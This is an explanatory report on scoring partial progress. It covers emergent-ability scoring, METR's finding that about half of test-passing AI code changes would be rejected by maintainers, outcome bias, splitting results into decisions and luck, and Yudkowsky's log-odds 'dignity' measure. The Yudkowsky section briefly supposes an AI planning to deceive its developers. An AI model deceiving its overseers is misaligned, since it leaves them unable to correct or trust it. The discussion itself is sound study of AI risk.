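A model that succeeds 3% of the time may score zero on a small test, so the ability seems to appear suddenly in a better model. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how much of each answer was wrong, and the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored better than chance. They also examined the abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for being close.

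Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that for many tasks people want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.6, but it is still useless, and any rule for how much credit it deserves would be arbitrary. Both sides can be right, because the steady gain in per-digit accuracy is evidence about how the next model will perform, while someone using the model as a calculator notices the steep rise in correct answers.

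Later work found that scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scores gave credit for being close. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) identified another difficulty. On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives the right option may rise from 20% to 30%, but the model will still answer wrongly if a wrong option has risen to 40%. Forecasting its score therefore requires tracking the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

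### Passing the tests and doing the job

An attempt may get a perfect score and still be unfinished if the checks cover only part of the job. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent proposes a change to the code, and the change passes if it satisfies automated tests. In the actual projects, a maintainer also has to accept it.

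Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 of the original human solutions, without knowing whether a model or a person had written each one. The projects had accepted all 47 human solutions years earlier, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

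After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) below the pass rate on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the problem.

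The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so it could easily be off by more than ten points, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The uncertainty is too small to account for the whole gap, but reporting the gap to a decimal place overstates its precision.

METR also asked the maintainers to rate each change's progress toward being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. The human solutions averaged about 90%, which suggests that many of the rejections were over details. If the models' changes had also failed only on details, a more lenient standard should have closed the gap with their automated test scores. But when METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the models still scored about half as high as on the automated tests. For this group of changes, the maintainers' partial scores and their yes-or-no decisions support the same conclusion.

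The agents had one attempt and could not respond to the review, whereas a human contributor normally would, so METR does not conclude that they are incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also found that acceptance was improving more slowly than test results, by 9.6 points a year. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

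Automated tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI notes that a project's tests are sometimes too strict because they were written to confirm one particular solution. In a small check, METR found a wrongly rejected solution for one of 27 issues.

A change that a maintainer has approved may still need a fix later. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 accepted changes by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' changes would. When an agent's change needed a fix, the same agent wrote it in about 70% of cases. Agents and people may take on different kinds of work, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of their code.

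METR's November 2026 update of its tests provides more recent evidence on work that no program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, models continued to improve rapidly at some tasks but were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. An automatic checklist might have given them substantial partial credit for having a title, a method and a scoring rule.

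### What to report

An honest report starts with the completion rate, along with the number of attempts, the time limit and who or what judged completion. It then gives the partial score for the same attempts and explains how the steps are weighted, because the choice of weights can change the score more than the choice of agent. Suppose an expense claim has 20 checkpoints, of which 18 are boxes on a form, one is asking the employee about a missing receipt, and one is submitting the claim. An agent that fills in every box and then stops earns 90% if all checkpoints count equally. If submitting the claim is worth half the credit and the other checkpoints split the rest equally, the same work earns 47%.

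The weights in a partial-credit score don't determine whether unfinished work has any value by itself. An agent that correctly renames 600 of 1,000 files has saved its user 60% of the job. An unsubmitted expense claim pays nothing, though the employee can submit it in a minute if she knows it is ready. A half-moved database may be worse than an untouched one. The value of unfinished work also affects how we judge the costs. In the tests by Li and colleagues, between 83% and 99% of each model's estimated budget went to tasks it never solved. If nobody can use the unfinished work, that money bought only information about the models.

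One practical way to value unfinished work is to measure how much time it saves the person who takes it over:

$$\text{time saved} = \text{time from scratch} - (\text{time to check} + \text{time to finish}).$$

If a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a change herself, but only 15 to check the agent's version and 30 to complete it, the agent has saved her 15 minutes. If completing it takes 50 minutes, she has lost five, even if the agent's version passed most of the tests. An evaluator might report that the agent finished 19 of 100 changes within an hour each, met 48% of equally weighted checkpoints on average, and left unfinished work that programmers took a median of five minutes longer to complete than to redo from scratch.

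## Judging a decision whose result was partly luck

A friend stakes some of a club's money on a bet with a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 50% chance of losing $5. Everyone in the club knows the odds. The bet is worth $2.50 on average (half of $10 minus half of $5), but the friend loses. The members have to decide whether to thank the friend or complain.

One reason for the others to thank the friend is that they would want anyone in the club to take the same bet tomorrow. If they complain after every loss, people will learn to avoid any bet that can lose, however good the odds.

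Others would give credit for results alone. Suppose the friend gets two units of praise for winning $10 and one unit of blame for losing $5. At even odds, that averages half a unit of praise per bet, so the friend still has a reason to take good bets, and nobody else has to assess them. This is useful when people disagree about the odds, because they can assign praise or blame without settling who is right. If the friend thought the chance of winning was 90% and the treasurer thinks it was 10%, the bet was worth $8.50 by the friend's estimate and −$3.50 by the treasurer's.

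Such a rule makes the friend bear the risk, though. A friend who dislikes one unit of blame more than they enjoy two units of praise will refuse the bet, and the club will miss out on an average gain of $2.50. Results also become informative only after many bets. The club has a 17% chance of an overall loss after ten such bets, and a chance below 0.1% after a hundred. The total is a fair way to judge someone who places hundreds of small bets, but a novelist may publish only five books, which is too few to judge her this way.

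### Outcome bias

People tend to rate a decision more highly when it turned out well, even if they know everything the decision maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey showed it in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988).

In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision was about a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had faced the same odds in both versions.

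Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but they too had rated the successful decisions higher. Four students wrongly believed they had ignored the outcome.

A patient's death might be a sign that the physician overlooked something, so Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, though he could not have foreseen which would happen.

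In another experiment, people predicted a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. They were told that hospital staff carried out every procedure, so a death could not be evidence that the physician who recommended the surgery had performed it badly. Ratings were still 3.4 points higher after good outcomes. The difference was small, but it came only from people who had said that outcomes should not affect their predictions.

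In the last experiment, outcome bias led people to prefer the worse decision maker. Each of 111 students imagined that another student would choose between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mixture. In some versions, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but after a red card it makes more sense to stay. Yet when the student drew red and won both times, 13 people became more willing to let that student decide for them again and only one became less willing. When the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

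Baron and Hershey found some evidence that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision, but only in some of the cases, and it could not explain the whole effect. Some people seem to treat luck as a personal trait; one participant thought a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions". Others may be applying a sensible rule, that bad results often come from bad decisions, in a situation designed to make it useless.

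Twenty students is a very small sample, so *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed. The table also gives the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

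| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | *d* | *d* in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The effects look at least twice as large as in 1988, but the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Students in the original study rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The new experiment is good evidence that the bias exists, though it used a single scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it cannot show whether success raises people's ratings or failure lowers them.

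The two groups of participants also disagreed about whether outcomes should count. Only 44 people in the online experiment said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success (*d* = 0.64, 95% CI 0.21 to 1.08). The other online participants may sincerely hold a different standard from the students of 1988. But the question about outcomes always came after the rating, so they may instead have been defending the rating they had just given.

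Basketball coaches make a similar mistake, with higher stakes. Aiyer and colleagues cite research that found coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it.

Outcome bias may affect people before there is a result to judge. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) found, contrary to their expectation, that people were keener to improve their chances of success when those chances were high. They suggest that people judge the effort in advance by the outcome they expect. A novelist who will probably be rejected either way may therefore see little point in a revision that would improve the chances of acceptance.

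### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists call it process accountability when an organisation asks people to justify how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability when it judges them by the result. Outcome bias seems to be a reason to prefer process accountability. A hospital that disciplined physicians after every death would discourage them from recommending the bypass operation, even to patients it would probably help.

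The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999. They concluded that people think most carefully when they know, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for justifications.

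Later work has been more favorable to outcome accountability. Tetlock and colleagues ran a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned people to answer for their methods, their accuracy, or both. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their methods, and their lead grew over time, though those who answered for their methods were better at passing on useful knowledge to others.

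Forecasting tournaments suit outcome accountability because forecasters make many predictions and soon learn whether they were right. Judging by outcomes also doesn't require anyone to know in advance which method works best. A judge who gives credit for following an approved method will give none to a person who has found a better one, and may give full credit to someone who follows the approved method without much thought.

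Despite their warnings, Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, because a judge often does not know what the decision maker knew, and the decision maker may have a reason to hide it. Suppose half of a company's managers are careful and succeed in 60% of their projects, while the other half are careless and succeed in 40%. If the company knows nothing else about a manager, one failure lowers the chance that she is careful from 50% to 40%, and five failures in a row lower it to about 12%. If the company has read her plans and knows she was careful, a failure should not change that conclusion.

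Outcomes also help people learn the odds. The student who drew a black card from the mystery deck had reason to avoid that deck next time, without needing to regret trying it. Likewise, a physician may learn something about the next patient from a drug that fails one patient, even if prescribing it was the right decision.

How much weight to give the result depends on how much the judge can find out about the decision and how often similar decisions come up. A club that knows the exact odds of a bet can ignore the result. An investor who cannot follow a fund manager's reasoning has little besides results to judge by, and should at least wait for a long record of them.

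### Dividing a result into decisions and luck

A judge who can estimate the chance of success at each stage can evaluate both the decision and the result. The friend's bet was worth $2.50 when the friend took it and −$5 when it was over. The decision contributed +$2.50 and luck contributed −$7.50, for a total loss of $5. If the bet had won, the decision would have contributed the same $2.50 and luck would have added $7.50. The members can thank the friend for the decision and still record the loss in the accounts.

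The same method works for a longer project if the judge notes the chance of success before and after each event. A change that follows from what someone chose to do counts toward their decisions. Any other change counts as luck. Suppose the novelist has finished a manuscript with a 30% chance of publication:

| Event | Chance before | Chance after | Decisions | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She rewrites the opening | 30% | 45% | +15 | |
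| An editor who loved the book loses his job | 45% | 20% | | −25 |
| She offers it to smaller publishers | 20% | 35% | +15 | |
| They all turn it down | 35% | 0% | | −35 |
| Total | | | +30 | −60 |

Her decisions raised her chance of success by 30 percentage points and luck lowered it by 60, for a total change of −30. The total had to be −30 because she started with a 30% chance and ended with none, and the changes in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The total therefore adds nothing to the rejection letters, and the useful information is how much of it came from her decisions and how much from luck.

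If one of the smaller publishers had accepted the book, her chance would have risen from 35% to 100% at the last step. Luck would have contributed +40 overall, for a total of +70. Her decisions would still have earned 30 points, so a literary agent deciding whether to take her on would have the same evidence of her judgement either way.

The score for a decision depends on what the judge thinks would have happened otherwise. In the first row, the judge started at 30% by assuming that the novelist would otherwise have sent out the manuscript with its old opening. A judge who assumed that any competent writer would rewrite a weak opening would have started at 45%, and the novelist would have scored zero for rewriting hers. If the judge assumes the best possible decisions throughout, nobody can score above zero, and the method becomes a count of mistakes. Any of these standards can be reasonable,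 but a judge who compares two people has to use the same one for both.

### Why luck averages zero

If the estimates are right, luck neither helps nor hurts on average. At the last step in the table, the novelist had a 35% chance of gaining 65 points and a 65% chance of losing 35:

$$0.35 \times 65 - 0.65 \times 35 = 0.$$

The same is true of events along the way. If there was an even chance that the editor would lose his job, and losing him would leave her at 20%, then keeping him must have been worth 70%. Otherwise the estimate of 45% beforehand was wrong, since it has to be the average of the two. In general, if $p_t$ is the chance of success given everything known at time $t$, and no one makes a decision that the estimate did not allow for, then

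$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{what is known at time } t\,] = p_t.$$

The estimate will usually move, but nobody can predict which way it will move on average. If the novelist knew that next week's news would probably raise her estimate by five points, with no matching risk of a fall, she would have a reason to raise it today.

A judge can check estimates without knowing the true chances. Estimates are calibrated if events that someone gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and calibrated estimates do not drift up or down on average. The estimates for a single book can still rise from 30% to 60% before it is rejected, and they may all have been good. But if a publisher's estimates nearly always fall over time, the early ones were too high.

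### Luck in poker

In poker, good cards can hide bad play for thousands of hands. Researchers who build poker programs have developed tools to separate skill from luck, including DIVAT and AIVAT. DIVAT compares a player's betting with what a fixed reference strategy would have done with the same cards. AIVAT starts from the money won or lost and subtracts an estimate of the part due to luck.

A simplified hand shows how such a correction works. Suppose a player will win $10 if the last card is good and nothing if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. Her position is worth $5 on average. A program wrongly estimates that she will win $8 with the good card and $2 with the bad one. Its estimates also average $5, so it counts the good card as $3 of good luck and the bad card as $3 of bad luck. After the correction, her result is $7 or $3 instead of $10 or nothing. It still averages $5 but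 varies much less.

The correction is fair even when the program's estimates are wrong. If the program swapped its estimates for the two cards, it would turn the results into $13 and −$3, which are noisier than before but still average $5. The chance of each card is known, and the program weights its estimates by those chances, so the amounts it subtracts average zero however poor the estimates are, though better estimates remove more of the noise.

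This protection is rare outside card games. No one knew the exact chance that the novelist's editor would lose his job. If her agent guesses both that chance and how much losing the editor matters, the luck he subtracts may not average zero, and his errors can become part of her score for decisions.

### When the estimates are wrong

The person who knows most about a project is often the one whose decisions are under review. A manager who wants to look good can claim that each of his decisions raised the chance of success by 30 points when it really raised it by 15. If he started at 30%, fell to 20% after a setback and then failed, his account would look like this:

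| Event | Honest estimates | Inflated estimates |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | +15 | +30 |
| Setback | −25 | −40 |
| Second decision | +15 | +30 |
| Failure | −35 | −50 |
| Total | −30 | −30 |

When someone divides a result into points for his decisions and points for luck, checking the total won't reveal that he has overrated his decisions, because each extra point he gives them is offset by a point of bad luck. An employer who pays people according to their decision scores gives them a reason to inflate those scores.

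It helps if someone with nothing to gain writes down the estimates before each decision and before each result. The timing matters even when the judge is honest. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff (1975) in which people who knew how an event had turned out were asked how likely that outcome would have seemed to someone who did not know. They gave higher probabilities than people who really did not know. This hindsight bias makes an unlucky failure look foreseeable. A judge without an earlier record can still review the decision from the decision maker's point of view, as Baron and Hershey recommend, but will find it hard to forget the result.

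An honest estimate can also rest on a false theory. Before the trial of heart drugs, a physician might sincerely have believed that suppressing a patient's extra heartbeats raised the chance of survival. The method would have credited every prescription as a good decision and attributed every death to bad luck, even though the prescriptions were doing harm. A reviewer who shared the theory would have approved them, so process accountability would also have missed the error, which only the trial exposed.

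Long runs of bad luck are therefore a reason to doubt the estimates. Suppose a manager gives ten separate projects a 35% chance at the final stage, and all ten fail. If the estimates were right, this would happen only about 1.3% of the time. Suppose his employer had thought beforehand that there was a one in ten chance that he was badly overconfident and the true figure was 5%. Ten failures in a row would be quite likely in that case, at about 60%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is overconfident is now

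$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.013} \approx 0.83.$$

The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently. If a single recession caused all ten to fail, the failures are closer to one piece of bad luck than to ten, and the employer has learned much less about the manager.

This check needs enough cases for luck to even out. If someone makes only one large attempt in a lifetime, the result can't show whether their estimates were any good. The problem is worse when the chance of success is tiny, because failure is likely whether the estimate was honest or inflated. Ten failures, for example, are weak evidence about whether a project's chance of success is 2% or 0.2%, since ten attempts would all fail 82% of the time in the first case and 98% of the time in the second.

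## Counting small gains when success is very unlikely

Suppose a year of revision would raise the novelist's chance of publication from 0.1% to 0.2%. She would double her chance but still almost certainly fail, so she may find it hard to start revising.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a graver version of this problem on April 1, 2022, in a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he helped found, works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Yudkowsky believed nobody was close to solving it and that some company would build an AI that killed everyone. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only take it from 0% to 0%, and he saw that this made it hard to keep working.

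Yudkowsky suggested that people aim for something they could still achieve, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. One of his examples was Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks, which might one day let someone warn a company's managers that their AI may be planning to deceive them. The managers might find reasons to go ahead anyway, and everyone would die. Yudkowsky thought this would still be more dignified than if nobody had tried to produce a warning.

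He also had a practical reason. His view of AI might be wrong in some way that made survival easier, but people could use that luck only if they had prepared for it. The work that makes failure more dignified also helps them prepare. He had been using the phrase for some months. Jeffrey Ladish notes in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that it comes up often in MIRI's published conversations from late 2021.

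Because of the date, readers wondered whether the post was a joke, and its last question asks this too. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might have to say if matters became desperate, and finally tells the questioner to work out what is true. A MIRI colleague explained, in a comment Yudkowsky had approved, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. MIRI had not adopted pessimism as a policy. A year earlier, five of its researchers had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 66% and 98% in a survey. When MIRI did later change its strategy, it gave policy and communications priority over research.

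The explanation did not reach everyone. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Secular Solstice's speech for a non-religious winter gathering, quotes the post, and the speaker admits to not knowing how seriously to take it.

### What one point is worth

Yudkowsky measures dignity in the log odds of humanity's survival. If $p$ is the chance of success, the log odds in bits are

$$L(p) = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

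A project earns one bit, or one dignity point, when it doubles the odds of success. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% earns almost exactly one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 66.7%, where the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1. The table shows how much one more bit adds to the chance of success from different starting points.

| Chance before | Log odds before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
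|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A graph of the chance of success against the log odds is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve and places humanity near the bottom.

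Measuring progress in bits gives early work more credit than measuring it in percentage points. If ten projects each double the odds of success, together they raise the chance from 0.1% to about 51%. The first project adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds 17 points, but only because the other nine came before it. In a different order, the same project would add a different number of points. It would still add one bit, because each doubling of the odds counts as one bit.

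Counting gains in bits works when each project multiplies the odds of success. This is roughly true at low odds if each project supplies a part that success requires. The method works less well for a project that offers a separate route to success, because more pessimistic people will count the same project as more bits. For example, if a backup plan adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success whatever else happens, someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% will count it as a full bit, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% will count it as less than a hundredth of a bit.

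One commenter, who disagreed with most of the post's factual claims, still liked its unit, log odds of survival, because people with very different expectations can agree on it. Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk of disaster at 99% and an optimist puts it at 20%. If researchers then solved a problem that both consider extremely important, Yudkowsky might lower his estimate to 98% and the optimist might lower theirs to 10%. The optimist's estimate of the risk has halved, while Yudkowsky's has fallen by only about 1%. In log odds of survival, however, the optimist's estimate has risen by 1.17 bits and Yudkowsky's by 1.01.

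Another commenter compared this to survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that land lies to the west but not how far away it is. An optimist expects to reach it in a few miles and a pessimist expects to drown, but they agree on how far they have swum and which way to go.

The commenter who liked the unit also sketched a model in which the agreement is exact. Researchers succeed if the quality of their work exceeds some threshold $t$. The quality varies by chance around an average $q$, following what statisticians call a logistic distribution with spread $s$. The natural log odds of success are then

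$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q-t}{s}.$$

Raising the average quality by one unit adds $1/s$ to the log odds of success, regardless of the threshold $t$, which optimists and pessimists disagree about.

The result does depend on the shape of the distribution. If quality is normally distributed, an improvement of one standard deviation is worth 4.1 bits to someone who starts three standard deviations below the threshold, but 2.4 bits to someone who starts at it. The pessimist and the optimist would then disagree about the value of the same work.

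### Comforting assumptions and desperate acts

A person facing very bad odds may decide to assume that something unlikely is true, because they would fail otherwise. For example, a researcher whose plan almost certainly won't work might reason that only the worlds where it works matter, and act as if it will.

Yudkowsky strongly objects to planning around unlikely assumptions. People rarely stop at one, because each new piece of bad news tempts them to make another. A researcher who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.03% chance of existing. He adds that expected value could justify at most one such assumption, and that the people who make them usually don't keep count.

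He also thinks that good luck, if it comes, will probably not take the form anyone hopes for. The people able to use it will be those who have kept an accurate picture of their situation. Someone who has spent years assuming that a favourite plan will work may fail to notice a different opportunity.

Yudkowsky also warns against rash acts such as lying or breaking the law, which may start to look justified when everything is at stake and normal methods seem hopeless. He argues that they would not work. For instance, someone might lie about how much hope there is in order to calm people and raise money. If an opportunity then appeared that required other people's trust and cooperation, the lies would have left those people no reason to give it. Wild schemes also take money and talent away from sounder work.

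One commenter argued for adopting a strategy that breaks ordinary moral rules if it improves the odds of success by even one in 100,000. Another pointed out that people judge such tiny benefits badly and often get the sign wrong. This reply is strong because an estimate of +0.001% is only meaningful if the person making it can rule out −0.001%, and nobody can do this for a drastic act in an unfamiliar situation.

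The log-odds score does not by itself discourage desperate plans, because someone who wrongly believes a plan will double the odds will credit themselves with a point for it. Yudkowsky relies on the word "dignity" to discourage such plans, since most people feel that lying or panicking is undignified before they calculate anything.

### A lottery that the score gets wrong

A commenter pointed out that maximising average log odds sometimes means choosing a lower chance of success. Suppose plan A has a 0.5% chance of success, while plan B is equally likely to turn out to have a 0.1% chance or a 1% chance. Plan B is the better choice because its overall chance is 0.55%, but plan A has the higher average log odds.

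| | Chance of success | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5% | −7.64 |
| Plan B, before learning which kind it is | 0.55% | −7.50 |
| Plan B, average after learning | 0.55% | −8.30 |

Before anyone knows which kind of plan it is, plan B scores higher than plan A. Once the kind is known, plan B scores either −9.96 or −6.63, an average of −8.30, so plan A looks better even though neither plan has changed.

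Learning the truth about plan B costs 0.80 bits on average, so a person who wants to keep their points has a reason to avoid finding out. The cost comes from the shape of the log-odds curve, which is concave below 50%, meaning that it bends downward and a fall in the chance costs more than an equal rise gains. (The comment calls the logarithm convex, which is a slip, but the conclusion is right.)

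This can lead to worse decisions as well as odd scores. Suppose a person who discovers that plan B is the poor kind can switch to a backup with a 0.2% chance of success. Checking which kind it is then raises the overall chance of success from 0.55% to 0.60%, but lowers the average score from −7.50 to −7.80. Someone trying to maximise the score would therefore choose not to check.

Above 50% the curve bends the other way, so the mistake reverses. A gamble with an even chance of 99% or 99.9% averages 99.45%, which is slightly worse than a certain 99.5%. Yet the gamble has higher average log odds, 8.30 compared with 7.64. Someone who maximizes average log odds will therefore be too cautious when failure is likely and take too many risks when success is likely.

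The two measures can also rank projects differently. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the situation is grim, with a 0.1% chance of success, and a 10% chance that it is much better, with a 50% chance of success. One project would add one bit if the situation is much better, and another would add two bits if it is grim.

| Project | Average gain in bits | Gain in overall chance of success |
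|---|---|---|
| Helps in the better case | 0.1 | 1.7 points |
| Helps in the grim case | 1.8 | 0.3 points |

The first project is about six times as valuable when measured by the chance of success. The researcher can choose it without making a comforting assumption, because they still think the better case has only a 10% chance of being true. They work on it because a bit adds far more to the chance of success in that case. The danger Yudkowsky describes is that the researcher will raise the 10% estimate without any new evidence.

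Yudkowsky's effort has depended more on the chance of success than on the log odds. He writes that he worked hardest, and partly burned out, when he thought survival was around 50% likely, because the same gain in log odds raises the chance of survival most near that point. If he had cared only about log odds, he would have had no reason to work harder then than now.

### The comparison with repeated bets

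A reply to the lottery objection defended the score as a short-term guide by comparing it to gambling. Suppose a gambler can stake all her money on a bet that doubles it 51% of the time and otherwise loses it all. The bet is profitable on average, but if she takes it ten times in a row, she has only a 0.12% chance of having any money left. If she expects more good bets later, she should stake only part of her money each time.

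The Kelly criterion, a well-known rule for such bets, maximises the average logarithm of her money. The reply applies the same idea to survival. People should try to raise their log odds of survival if they expect many more chances to do so, don't expect a single large gain in probability, and might eventually reach the point where further gains are worth less.

"Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility" shows that repetition alone does not justify the logarithm. Its example is a gambler who starts with $100 and makes 100 bets, each equally likely to double or halve her money. If she wins exactly half, she ends with $100. With one more win she has $400, and with one fewer she has $25. These two results average $212.50, so a gambler who cares only about average money will like the bets, even though she will typically just break even.

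The last of the three conditions is therefore essential. Money can keep growing, but a chance of success cannot exceed 100%. This limit can favour log odds, as an invented example shows. A group starts with a 0.1% chance of success and can undertake one project per round. A steady project always doubles the odds. A risky one is equally likely to multiply them by five or cut them in half. The risky project raises the odds more on average, by a factor of 2.75, but adds an average of only 0.66 bits to the log odds, compared with one bit for the steady project.

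| Rounds | Chance of success with steady projects | Chance of success with risky projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 51% | 29% |

Choosing projects by their log-odds score is a mistake with one round or five, when the group does better with risky projects, but it is the right choice with ten. This is because eight successes with risky projects already take the group to 99%, so two more add almost nothing.

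The commenter who had raised the lottery objection replied that a group that knows it can double its odds ten times already has a 51% chance of success, not 0.1%, because calibrated estimates do not change in a predictable direction. The 0.1% is the group's chance of success if it stopped work today.

A pessimist can still use the defence by treating the ten rounds as unlikely. Suppose the group has a 1% chance of getting all ten, and otherwise nothing it does will matter. Its overall chance of success is then about 0.5% with steady projects and 0.3% with risky ones, so log odds remain a good guide in the only case where the choice matters. But if the group might get just two or three rounds that matter, the risky projects may be better again. So whether the log-odds score helps depends on how many opportunities people expect, which is hard to estimate when they can't yet name any.

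The discussion settled on different aims for the long and short term. Over the long term, people should aim for the highest chance of success. In the short term, while that chance is tiny, they can pursue gains in log odds that build on each other. These gains give people something to care about this week when the final aim is distant. Singh and colleagues' simulated learner similarly ate more when its reward included a small penalty for thirst.

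Commenters also compared the score to partial credit for game-playing programs, which may receive rewards for clearing levels or collecting key items when the aim is to finish the whole game. They compared it to WalkSAT too, a method for problems whose solution must satisfy every condition on a long list. WalkSAT changes one part of a failed solution at a time, usually to reduce the number of broken conditions. A school timetable with three clashes is still unusable, but it is probably closer to working than one with ten.

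Small gains do not always lead to the goal. A program that collects key items can keep collecting them without finishing the game. WalkSAT sometimes makes random changes because steady improvement can lead it to a timetable that no single change will fix.

### Which points people can safely keep

In potential-based shaping, the designer takes back any credit the learner still holds at the end, so that the credit does not change the goal. Dignity points cannot work this way because they are meant to let people keep something after a failure, and a score that returned to zero would not comfort them.

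Whether people can keep such points without changing their goal depends on how they measure progress. The derivation below is this report's own application of shaping theory and does not come from Yudkowsky or his commenters. It assumes that estimates are calibrated and that the starting estimate, $p_0$, is fixed before anyone chooses a plan.

Suppose a person earns the change in the estimated chance of success after every event, with no discounting. The gains and losses in between cancel, so if the person stops counting when the estimate is $p_T$, the total is $p_T - p_0$. For any plan π, a calibrated estimate is on average equal to the plan's true chance of success, so

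$$\mathbb{E}[\text{points}] = \mathbb{E}[p_T] - p_0 = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi) - p_0.$$

Since $p_0$ is the same for every plan, the plan with the most points on average is the one most likely to succeed. The person can keep the points, and their average total is the same whether they stop counting early or wait for the result. Plan B from the lottery earns 0.05 percentage points more than plan A whether or not anyone learns which kind it is.

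With log odds, the total is $L(p_T) - L(p_0)$, and its average depends on how much the estimate has moved as well as on the chance of success. This is why plan B falls behind plan A once people learn more about plan B. A person can also raise their average score by stopping before the news arrives. They have to stop before the final result, because a certain failure has log odds of minus infinity, which no number of points can offset.

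Other curved scores, such as the square root of the chance, have the same flaw. For a score Φ to be unaffected by information, it must satisfy

$$\Phi(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(p-d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(p+d)$$

whenever news is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by $d$. Among continuous scores, only a straight line does this. A person can still choose the scale. The novelist who doubles her chance from 0.1% to 0.2% could count in thousandths of a percentage point and award herself 100 points.

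People with a distant goal can therefore use the chance of success to choose between plans, and bits to compare contributions made at different times or by people who disagree about the odds. If plans rank differently on the two measures, they should choose the one with the higher chance of success.

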